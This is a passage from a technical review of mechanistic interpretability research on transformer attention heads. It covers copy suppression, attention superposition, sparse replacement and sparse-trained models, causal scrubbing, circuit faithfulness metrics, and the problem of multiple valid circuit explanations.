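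In the examples Luger and colleagues traced, including a program that classifies sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers, the OV circuit always copied what the head attended to. The query contained a feature indicating that the model was about to produce some kind of content, and the key contained a feature marking the relevant content. These features differed between examples. But when Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights, the features closest to it afterward were also markers of relevant content. Those features had been nearly perpendicular to it in the residual stream, so the key weights brought them together. For a year feature in the line-width head, the nearest features were all about years.

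Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single function, retrieving whatever the model is about to mention. They are not fully convinced, because they looked at only a handful of examples. "Relevant content" could also fit many things, and they have no description precise enough to test on every example.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) precisely describes what one head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small does. The head was already known as a negative name mover in the name circuit. On repeated random tokens, it also lowers the logit of the token that an induction head would copy. The paper explains both behaviors with one rule. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers its logit,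 which makes "war" more likely.

The head's weights fit this rule. For 85 per cent of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits fall most. For 96 per cent, a query representing a prediction of a token matches that token's own key better than any other. The rule also explains some self-repair. Ablating the name movers, the heads that copy a name, leaves this head with less to suppress. This head and a similar one in the next layer together accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair after that ablation.

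To measure how much of the head's behaviour the rule covers, McDougall and colleagues ran the model on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and restricted the head in two ways:

1. They kept its output only from the 5 per cent of tokens in the context that earlier layers predicted most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages.
2. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the attended token itself.

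They compared this with removing the head's direct contribution altogether:

$$
\text{share explained}=1-\frac{\overline D_{\text{restricted}}}{\overline D_{\text{removed}}}
$$

Each *D* is the average KL divergence between the altered and the original predictions. For example, if removing the head gave 0.100 and restricting it gave 0.023, the share would be 77 per cent. The actual share was 76.9 per cent.

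This is an unusually complete account of a head, but the share falls to 45 per cent when the effect is measured by the average size of the change in loss instead of the KL divergence. The same restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so a score of 50 per cent would not be strong evidence of copy suppression. The test also takes the head's attention weights as given, and the rule explains these less well than it explains what the head writes. When McDougall and colleagues calculated attention only from how strongly the model was predicting each token, they recovered 25 per cent of the head's effect, or 61 per cent after adjustments such as including related words.

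### A rule that works on test sentences

Luger and colleagues found a rule for another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku by writing their own sentences. The head attends mostly between places, people and teams, but often between ones that don't belong together. For example, it attends from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, but not to Modrić, who did. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

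The head was tested on 185 sentences that each list five cities and then say that all are in a certain country, although one is not. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the country's own cities. The head's weights produce this effect. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key weights are applied, the average is −0.47, while for cities in other countries it is about zero.

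In ordinary text the pattern was much less clear. Some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had attended from this "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia there. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell to 0.08, as the rule predicts. But when they substituted other African countries, the median was 0.27, so the difference in country can't fully explain the 0.87.

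The 98 per cent figure measures how well the rule works on sentences written to test it, not how much of the head's behaviour it explains. Luger and colleagues think the rule covers only part of what the head does even with places.

### What a head's label can mean

Labels that describe only an attention pattern are the easiest to check. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) measured how much attention the heads in small Pythia models gave to the previous token in ten English stories, and found that the heads behaved much the same in all of them. But such a label doesn't specify what information the head moves.

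A label that comes from a task is best read as a description of what the head does on prompts like the ones tested. The head may have a different main job, and it may not do the named job in every case the name suggests. A claim about the main job needs a measurement on ordinary text, and the available ones are hard to compare. The 76.9 per cent for copy suppression covers all the head's changes to the model's predictions, including harmful ones, while the 38.2 per cent for succession covers only the reduction in loss where the head helps.

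Ablating a head removes all of its functions at once. If a model gets worse at a task after losing its strongest induction heads, the cause may be the loss of some function other than induction.

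## Replacing or retraining attention to get simpler circuits

One head can do several unrelated jobs, and one job may be spread over several heads. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with the superposition of features in neurons. If it is common, the head is a poor unit of explanation, because each head's attention map shows only part of a job, mixed with others. Some researchers have therefore trained replacements for attention layers that have many more heads, each simpler than the originals. Others have retrained the language model itself to use fewer connections.

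### One job in several heads

In the informal 2025 Anthropic note *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for attention superposition in an 18-layer transformer. They trained multitoken transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate a single layer using 100,000 features. Each feature reads something at one position and writes it at another. A weighted sum of the attention patterns of the layer's heads determines where the feature reads.

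Suppose two heads each put half of their attention on the right name. Because the heads also serve other functions, one puts the rest on a comma and the other on a verb. A feature that weights the two heads equally puts 0.5 on the name and 0.25 each on the comma and the verb, so the name stands out more clearly than in either head's attention map.

When each feature could use only one head, the transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. Jermyn and colleagues treated this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. Some functions also seem to be spread across layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the values from layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders. Induction was less spread out, since its features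 relied mainly on known induction heads.

### Anthropic's wide attention layer

The transcoders take the heads' attention patterns as given, so they can't explain them. The group's first and more ambitious attempt was a replacement layer with many heads and its own attention patterns, trained to give the same output as the original layer. To keep each head simple, they tried many penalties and favoured one of the form

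$$
\bigl(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\bigr)^{\beta},\qquad \tfrac12<\beta<1
$$

where ‖·‖\_\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The penalty should separate unrelated jobs but keep an induction head whole. For example, let *β* be 3/4 and every singular value 1. Two unrelated skip-trigrams cost 2 in separate heads and (2 × 2)^0.75 ≈ 2.8 in a shared one. An induction head that matches ten features and copies ten others costs (10 × 10)^0.75 ≈ 32. Splitting it into one-dimensional heads would take one for each of the 100 combinations, at a cost of 100.

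Some heads in the replacement layer implemented particular skip-trigrams, and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were always messy. Jermyn and colleagues mostly blamed the training. Large numbers of heads were hard to run efficiently, and they had many settings to choose and no clear measure of which version was better. They set the method aside for simpler experiments, although they thought it could probably work.

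One of those experiments tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of one-dimensional query and key features. The rebuilt patterns did not match the originals well with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, including one for surnames and one for syllables in words starting with C or K.

### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

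He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, got further by simplifying what each head writes but not how it attends. Their replacement layer, Lorsa, has thousands of heads, each of which reads one number from every position and writes in one direction:

$$
z^h_t=\sum_{s\le t}A^h_{t,s}\,(w^h_V\cdot x_s),\qquad \text{output}_t=\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top }K}z^h_t\,w^h_O
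$$

At each position, only the *K* heads with the largest *z* contribute. Training minimises the squared difference between their combined output and the original layer's output. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 heads of each layer, and 64 are active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 heads of each layer, and 128 are active per token.

The queries and keys could not be made one-dimensional, because in Pythia-160M the error rose sharply when they had fewer than the original 64 dimensions. To save parameters, He and colleagues made each group of 64 Lorsa heads share one QK circuit, which leaves 96 QK circuits per layer. A group is therefore much like an ordinary head with most of its output dimensions switched off at any moment.

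Many Lorsa heads have narrow functions. When Llama processes "36+62=", three of them bring information about the first number to the equals sign. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. In Pythia, one Lorsa head performs induction only for "you", and two of the original induction heads contribute almost equally to it.

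He and colleagues also counted how many original heads it took to account for 90 per cent of each Lorsa head in Pythia. About half of the Lorsa heads needed only one, about a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. (In their main text, they say that only about 25 per cent are spread over several heads, which doesn't match this count.) Attention superposition seems common, but many functions still depend mainly on one head.

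In one set of tests on Pythia, Lorsa left 11.3 per cent of the variance in the attention output unexplained, compared with 12.4 per cent when He and colleagues copied the original heads' QK weights and froze them. Learning new attention patterns therefore helped only a little. Most Lorsa heads were inactive, and the method cannot capture functions spread over several layers. Early attempts to find Lorsa heads linked by Q- or K-composition also failed, although He and colleagues did trace an induction circuit in a two-layer model after replacing both its attention and its MLP layers.

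### Replacing attention and MLP layers together

He and colleagues belong to OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University. The team has since combined Lorsa with transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba, and calls the result a complete replacement model. The release dates to April 2026, according to the *Qwen3-1.7B* page on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models.

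Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that the new graphs, unlike the attribution graphs described earlier, show each Lorsa head as its own node. For each head, they also list the query features, key features and query-key feature pairs that contributed most to its attention. A user can therefore see which heads move information from "Dallas" towards the answer "Austin", and why those heads attended to "Dallas".

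*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) sets two requirements for a replacement model: it should fully explain the behaviour on its own, and changes to it should have the same effects as changes to the original. Lorsa is trained only to match outputs on ordinary text, which doesn't directly reward meeting either requirement. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* showed that an MLP replacement can match outputs while skipping steps, and an attention replacement might do something similar. Lorsa also learns its own QK weights, so its heads may attend to a token for different reasons than the original heads do. Applying QK attribution to the original heads avoids this problem but requires analysing many heads at once.

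### Training GPT-2 to use fewer connections

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the language model instead of describing it with a substitute. They took finished models and trained them further with a gate on every connection between two positions:

$$
A_{t,s}=g_{t,s}\,\operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad g_{t,s}\in\{0,1\},\qquad P(g_{t,s}=1)=\sigma(q_t\cdot k_s)
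$$

If the softmax weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 and only the first gate is open, the head writes 0.84 times the first value and nothing from the others. Ordinary attention can't do this, because its weights are never exactly zero. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the loss at a target, and the pressure to close gates increases when the loss falls below it.

GPT-2's loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 with only 0.22 per cent of its connections open, which is fewer than ten per head on the 64-token texts used in training. With 0.44 per cent open, the loss of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

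Draye and colleagues then measured how many heads they had to keep to preserve 90 per cent of a model's preference for the right answer. For repeating a sequence of letters, the sparse version of GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the ordinary one 61. The 9 heads had much cleaner induction patterns. Across the tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

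They also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and compared ten attribution graphs. To account for 90 per cent of an edge's attribution, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. Calculating how attention carried the edges in a graph took minutes instead of hours, because closed connections contribute nothing.

For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80 per cent of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small", while the ordinary model needed more than forty. Features for "opposite" and "large" both affected the keys of the five heads. Draye and colleagues say this agrees with the account by Kamath and colleagues, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku the "opposite" features acted through the queries, so the sparse model and Haiku may find antonyms in somewhat different ways.

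### A circuit of nine weights

Sparse attention still leaves the weights inside each head dense. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained new models on Python code, with most of the weights set to zero. After every training step they kept only the largest entries of each matrix, and the sparsest models ended with about one nonzero weight in 1,000. A separate dense table stored which token tends to follow which, so the sparse weights didn't have to store these statistics in the direct path.

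The nodes in these circuits are much smaller than heads. Each is a single neuron, one query, key or value channel of a head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each edge is one nonzero weight. For 20 tasks with two possible answers, Gao and colleagues searched for the fewest nodes that could keep the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86 per cent for the right answer. They set all other nodes to their average over the training text. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code.

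One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. The earliest MLP layer computes two signals from the token embeddings. One is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key. Its query is nearly constant, so it attends to the opening mark from any position.
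3. The head uses the second signal as its value. A positive output makes a double mark more likely, and a negative output makes a single one more likely.

Suppose the opening mark scores 5 and the other 19 tokens score 0. The mark receives 89 per cent of the attention. If its value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head writes 0.89 or −0.89. The QK circuit directs attention to the mark and the OV circuit writes its type, much as in the one-layer models.

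Gao and colleagues checked the claim about the query by fixing it at a constant value on all the training text. This raised the loss about a sixth as much as removing the query-key channel did. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between the rest of the network and the two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel, so these components evidently have some other uses.

Another circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. An early head copies the name `current` to the token that gives the variable's initial value. When the name appears again, a later head matches it with the stored copy and retrieves that value. This is essentially the induction circuit, with the same K-composition, but it retrieves a type instead of predicting the next token.

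A third circuit counts how deeply a list is nested, so that the model can choose between one closing bracket and two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole context, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. This suggests that the model will miss nesting in long lists, because extra tokens lower the average. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, which is less than the 0.1 that one bracket gives among 10. As predicted, the full sparse model failed on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

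Sparse models, which have simpler circuits, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. With the total number of parameters held fixed, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights have smaller circuits and predict better, but Gao and colleagues could not yet keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Milder restrictions have smaller drawbacks. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, limited how heads could mix information in a 29-million-parameter model, which raised its loss by 2.5 to 8 per cent.

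### Circuits that pruning creates

A small circuit can do a task well even if the full model doesn't use it. Gao and colleagues showed that removing the circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged its performance, so the model needs those nodes. But they acknowledged that their circuits don't pass stricter tests of faithfulness.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits are smaller, but showed that the circuits could still mislead. Drori used the pruning method to search for a circuit that continues "when leo went to the woods," with "is", and the same sentence about a girl with "when". A competent language model would not make these predictions, yet the method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed this task correctly more than 95 per cent of the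 time. The natural version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

Pruning also changed how parts of the model worked. In one full model, a head attended strongly to the name in the sentence. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the same head attended evenly to everything. The head still worked because its remaining value nodes responded almost only to names. An explanation based on this circuit would leave out the QK half of the head.

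In another test, the model had to predict the final pronoun in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The correct rule is to use the pronoun that fits the first name. A wrong rule works equally well if the two people always differ in gender, which is to use the opposite gender from the second name. Drori pruned only on sentences where the two people differed in gender, and many of the 77 successful runs produced circuits that used only the wrong rule. Those circuits almost always failed on sentences with two people of the same gender, whereas the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent.

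Drori removed nodes by setting them to zero, because this gave smaller circuits than replacing them with their averages, as Gao and colleagues had done. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but they would have had around 100 nodes even for choosing a pronoun. The criticism therefore applies most directly to Drori's version of the method. Drori also says that the criticism concerns the pruning and not the sparse training.

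A reply to the post suggested a harder test, in which the researcher chooses which nodes to keep and an optimiser then picks which of the others to remove to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit should fail this test if it works only because the effects of removed nodes happen to cancel.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without pruning for a task. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for where in a text the weight matters. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and in a separate run only where it didn't. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units and restoring it where the rule applies cuts that increase to 2, the rule recovers 80 per cent of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule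 doesn't apply cuts the increase to 9, the opposite of the rule recovers 10 per cent. A weight passed if its rule recovered at least 75 per cent, the opposite recovered at most 25 per cent, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

| Model | Passed on one new sample (%) | Passed reliably on ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2 | 9.6 |
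| Drori, dense | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Sparse training therefore makes single weights easier to describe, even outside tasks chosen by a researcher. However, most nonzero weights had no reliable description, and the rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. The test sampled weights only from MLP layers, so it provides no evidence about attention weights.

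### From the sparse model back to the original

Even a perfect explanation of a sparse model may not apply to a dense one. Draye and colleagues kept GPT-2's loss almost unchanged, but the number of heads used for the copying task fell from 61 to 9, which suggests that retraining changed how the model copies. Part of the drop could come from removing heads that the original didn't need. Until the two mechanisms are compared, the sparse circuit is only a hypothesis about the original GPT-2.

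Gao and colleagues gave several reasons to expect a connection in their case. The sparse and dense models predicted the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts. But models using different methods would also do this if those tokens were simply hard to predict. The shared failure on long lists is better evidence because it came from the details of the sparse circuit, although other ways of counting brackets could also fail on long lists.

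Their most direct attempt trained a sparse model together with "bridges", simple maps that translate its internal vectors into those of an existing dense model and back. They changed the sparse model's quotation mark signal from double to single, translated the change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task, choosing between a colon and a new line, had a weaker effect. These edits show that the dense model uses a matching signal, but not that it computes the signal the same way.

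In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that having to train a new model is a downside, but he accepts it because it makes the circuits very clean. Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to explain a whole frontier model. To learn which circuits to look for, they suggest building sparse models that are up to about as capable as GPT-3. They also suggest the alternative of training a bridged sparse model only on text where a large model might deceive or refuse.

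## How well the tests support a circuit explanation

Some of the circuits that Drori found by pruning performed their task almost perfectly and still misdescribed the full model. Other tests can mislead in the same way, because each checks only part of what an explanation claims. For example, when Wang and colleagues ran the 26 heads in their circuit alone, they found that these heads were nearly enough to choose between two names. They would have gotten the same result even if they had been wrong about what each head does.

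### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, proposed a test that also covers the roles of the parts. The researcher writes a hypothesis stating which parts of the model matter, what they read from and what each one represents. In a single run, the method then replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. If performance falls, the hypothesis is incomplete or contains an error.

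Suppose a network receives three numbers and outputs whether at least one of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines their results, and part C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the method can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also above 3. It can replace C's activation with one from any input. It then applies the same rule to the values each part receives. Since A should depend only on the first number, anything A receives from the other two can come from yet another input.

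The replacements always come from real inputs. Chan and colleagues argue that a researcher who calls a part irrelevant usually means it carries no information about the right answer. Using zeros or averages instead would also change the output's usual size and range.

The score compares the loss after scrubbing with the loss of the intact model and a baseline:

$$
\text{performance recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{baseline}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}}-L_{\text{model}}}
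$$

The score is 100 per cent if scrubbing leaves the model's performance unchanged and 0 if performance drops to the baseline, but it can be below 0 or above 100 per cent.

### The simple induction circuit recovers 35 per cent

In the post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the Redwood team tested the standard account of induction on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They used web text and measured the loss only after tokens where induction often helps more than knowing which token usually comes next. The intact model's loss was 0.160. For the baseline, they replaced the outputs of the two induction heads with outputs from unrelated text, which raised the loss to 0.213. The heads therefore reduced the loss by 0.053, and the test was how much of that reduction an explanation could preserve.

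The standard account makes three claims about where an induction head gets its information. When the researchers scrubbed everything that each claim leaves out, one claim at a time, they recovered the following shares:

- The values come only from the token embeddings: 90 per cent.
- The keys come only from what the previous-token head copies from the token before: 79 per cent.
- The queries come only from the token embeddings: 51 per cent.

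With all three restrictions at once, they recovered 35 per cent, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. They then relaxed the account step by step.

| Hypothesis | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Simple account | 35% |
| 1. Also allow the average effect of all first-layer heads' attention to the current token, and to the previous token for the keys | 62% |
| 2. Also let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 76% |
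| 3. Also let the previous-token head, and three heads that attend to copies of the current token, work normally in the queries and keys | 91% |
| 4. As in 2, but in the queries treat those three heads as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |
| 5. As in 4, but let the previous-token head behave differently around some quotation marks and common words | 89% |

The simple account describes these heads poorly, although it identifies a real part of what they do. It is least accurate about the query, which depends on earlier tokens and the output of several first-layer heads as well as the current token. The corrected composition diagram for Elhage and colleagues' model had already given some evidence of this. When the Redwood team asked some of the researchers who worked on *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* to guess the figure, their answers were roughly right.

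An explanation that recovers a lower percentage can still be the better one. The third refinement recovers more than the fourth, but mainly because it leaves four heads unchanged, with no account of what they contribute. The fourth specifies what three of those heads do and recovers only five percentage points less.

The same trade-off appeared in a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Chan and colleagues tested one claim about which three heads matter for the output and two about how those heads get their information. Combining the first claim with either of the others gave scores of 88 and 84 per cent, and combining all three gave 72 per cent. The full hypothesis mixed activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run, so small errors could add up.

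### What a scrubbing score can miss

A wrong hypothesis can still score well. If two features nearly always occur together in the data, the method can't distinguish a detector for one from a detector for the other. A hypothesis can also score better by leaving out a part that works against the right answer, as in ACDC's searches. Chan and colleagues suggest letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever this changes the result most, which would expose such omissions.

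Other hypotheses are hard to test. The method needs two inputs with exactly the same value of a feature, which is a problem for features that vary continuously. It also needs enough suitable examples, and the web may contain only one text with a given first name at three given positions.

It is also unclear what counts as a good score. A few months after the post was published, one of the method's creators commented on it, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The commenter thought that 95 per cent would have suggested a basically correct explanation, but could not say whether much lower-scoring explanations were useful approximations or practically worthless.

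Variengien, who helped find the name circuit, also applied causal scrubbing to it. His test let the MLP layers run freely and kept normal inputs only for the circuit's heads, separately for queries, keys, values and positions. Buck Shlegeris, another of the method's creators, later called the team's results on this circuit "mediocre". Shlegeris now doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy size, and would rather judge methods by whether they help with a practical task. Another commenter found that published explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic held up quite well, so low scores are not inevitable.

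### The same circuit at 87 per cent, above 100 and below 0

Most studies use the simpler faithfulness score, which measures how much of a model's performance remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind such a score, including whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, what to replace them with, and at which token positions. No two of the seven studies they compared made the same set of choices.

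Wang and colleagues' 87 per cent for the name circuit came from averaging the outputs of whole heads, and they kept a circuit head's real output only at the positions where they had assigned it a job. Miller and colleagues changed these choices one at a time:

- Ablating connections instead of heads raised the score substantially. At the circuit's own positions, the median was well over 100 per cent.
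- Using outputs from another prompt instead of averages generally lowered it.
- Ablating the rest of the model at every position, without treating the circuit's own positions separately, also lowered it.

Across all the combinations, some scores were above 100 per cent and others below 0. A score above 100 means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does, and a negative score means that it favours the wrong name. The test on connections at specific positions goes far over 100, which is especially awkward because that version of the test matches the published circuit most closely.

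The score also depends on whether the results are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's result by the model's. Suppose the model favours the right name by 4 logits on one prompt and by 1 on another, while the circuit favours it by 3 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 2.5/2.5, or 100 per cent. Averaging the two percentages, 75 and 200, gives 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the first method, which gave lower scores on their data. The average also hides large differences between prompts, a few of which scored tens of thousands of per cent, so a good average can come partly from errors that cancel out.

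In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, a circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays shows how misleading a low score can be. There were three possible sports, so guessing would be right a third of the time. When Miller and colleagues replaced the rest of the model's activations with those from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, the circuit was never right. Its score was very different when they used average activations instead. It scored zero in the first test because the replacement activations promote a wrong sport, which the circuit has to overcome. The zero doesn't contradict the claim of the researchers who found the circuit, because they wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find every part it needs.

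Different ablations test different tasks, so no single one is correct. Replacing outputs outside the circuit with their averages over similar sentences keeps the information that a name should come next, so this tests how the circuit chooses between names. Replacing them with zeros removes that information, so the circuit must also work out that it needs a name. A faithfulness score means little unless the researcher says which of these tasks it covers.

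### A control that random neurons don't provide

A common check is to compare a selected group of parts with a random group of the same size. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows how a group can pass this check without carrying the information it seems to carry. The study concerns MLP neurons, but the same problem could arise with attention heads.

Yavuz tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on choosing a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on rephrased and new questions. Yet replacing their activations with those from other capital questions hardly changed the preference. Their activations were nearly constant across questions, at about 2.5 with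 a typical deviation of 0.12. The model depends on this constant signal, but there was no sign that the signal carries information about any particular capital.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the question of whether a score is high enough with statistical tests. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

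- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each beat the other on about half of the prompts. The tolerance was 10 percentage points either way.
- **Independence:** once the circuit has been removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit should matter. The test adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the added connections, and uses the resulting small change as a standard for what an unnecessary connection does.

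The tests covered two circuits in models built from known programs and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. One of these four, in a four-layer attention-only model, predicts the next variable name in a Python function's docstring (its documentation).

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
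| Docstring, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names, GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is very strict. A circuit that does slightly worse than the model on 90 per cent of prompts fails, even if the difference is only a hundredth of a logit each time. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data did not reveal a violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss one.

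The failures on minimality are more informative. About half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and a fifth of those in the name circuit, could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. But some of these may look unnecessary only because others can do the same job. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces this problem to common definitions of faithfulness, which assume that removing one part has the same effect whether or not another is present.

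Two less strict tests compare the circuits with random ones. The name and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30 per cent. The published circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, even though most of them fail the ideal standard.

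Removing a circuit turned out to be a poor test of its quality. For the name and greater-than tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing *every* connection in the model when the replacement activations came from altered prompts, but not when they were zeros. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, *Query Circuits* (2025) found that what remained after removing a circuit had a faithfulness score of only 0.1 to 0.2, but that randomly constructed circuits scored in the same range. A low score for the remainder doesn't show that the removed part was the right circuit, since almost any incomplete set of connections would score low.

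### Many explanations for one behaviour

Even a circuit that passed every test might have rivals that pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, argue that this is to be expected under the field's present standards. Their argument has four premises:

1. A mechanistic explanation says what algorithm a network uses and where in the network each step takes place.
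2. Researchers accept an explanation if it meets one of two standards. Either a circuit reproduces the behaviour and its parts have a consistent interpretation, or the steps of a proposed algorithm respond to interventions in the same way as some set of neurons.
3. Two explanations of the same behaviour conflict if they propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places.
4. In networks small enough to check exhaustively, many conflicting explanations meet these standards perfectly.

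It follows that meeting the standards does not establish that an explanation is the only correct one.

The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for this is "*a* or *b*, but not both". Another is "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". The two algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

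The second standard in the argument tests these steps by interchange. If the first algorithm runs on the input (0, 0) but its step "*a* or *b*" is set to the value it has on (1, 0), the answer changes from false to true. If a neuron represents this step, replacing its activation on (0, 0) with its activation on (1, 0) should change the network's answer in the same way.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this network that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They also tested two candidate algorithms by interchange, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways. When they trained many networks, none had just one circuit interpretation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five.

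Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, but did not solve the problem. More realistic data did not solve it either. The last few layers of a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The number of circuits is weaker evidence against circuit explanations than it seems. Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit with everything else deleted, and Drori's results showed that a circuit can work alone even if the full network doesn't use it. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only by a few extra neurons that do little. The interchange results are harder to dismiss, because those interventions take place in the whole network.

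One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. This is reasonable for someone who only wants a tool, but it leaves out part of what many researchers mean by a mechanism. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), for instance, requires explanations to be causal, falsifiable and about what really happens inside the model, though it allows that other explanations may be useful rules of thumb.

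Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation. In these experiments, more than one explanation remained even by that criterion, and it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different account because it has one more neuron. A more promising answer is to raise the standards, such as by requiring an explanation to cover all the network's internal states and justify any omissions. Méloux and colleagues favour exploring this, but they also consider the possibility that the evidence will never determine a single explanation.

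### Do the rivals disappear in language models?

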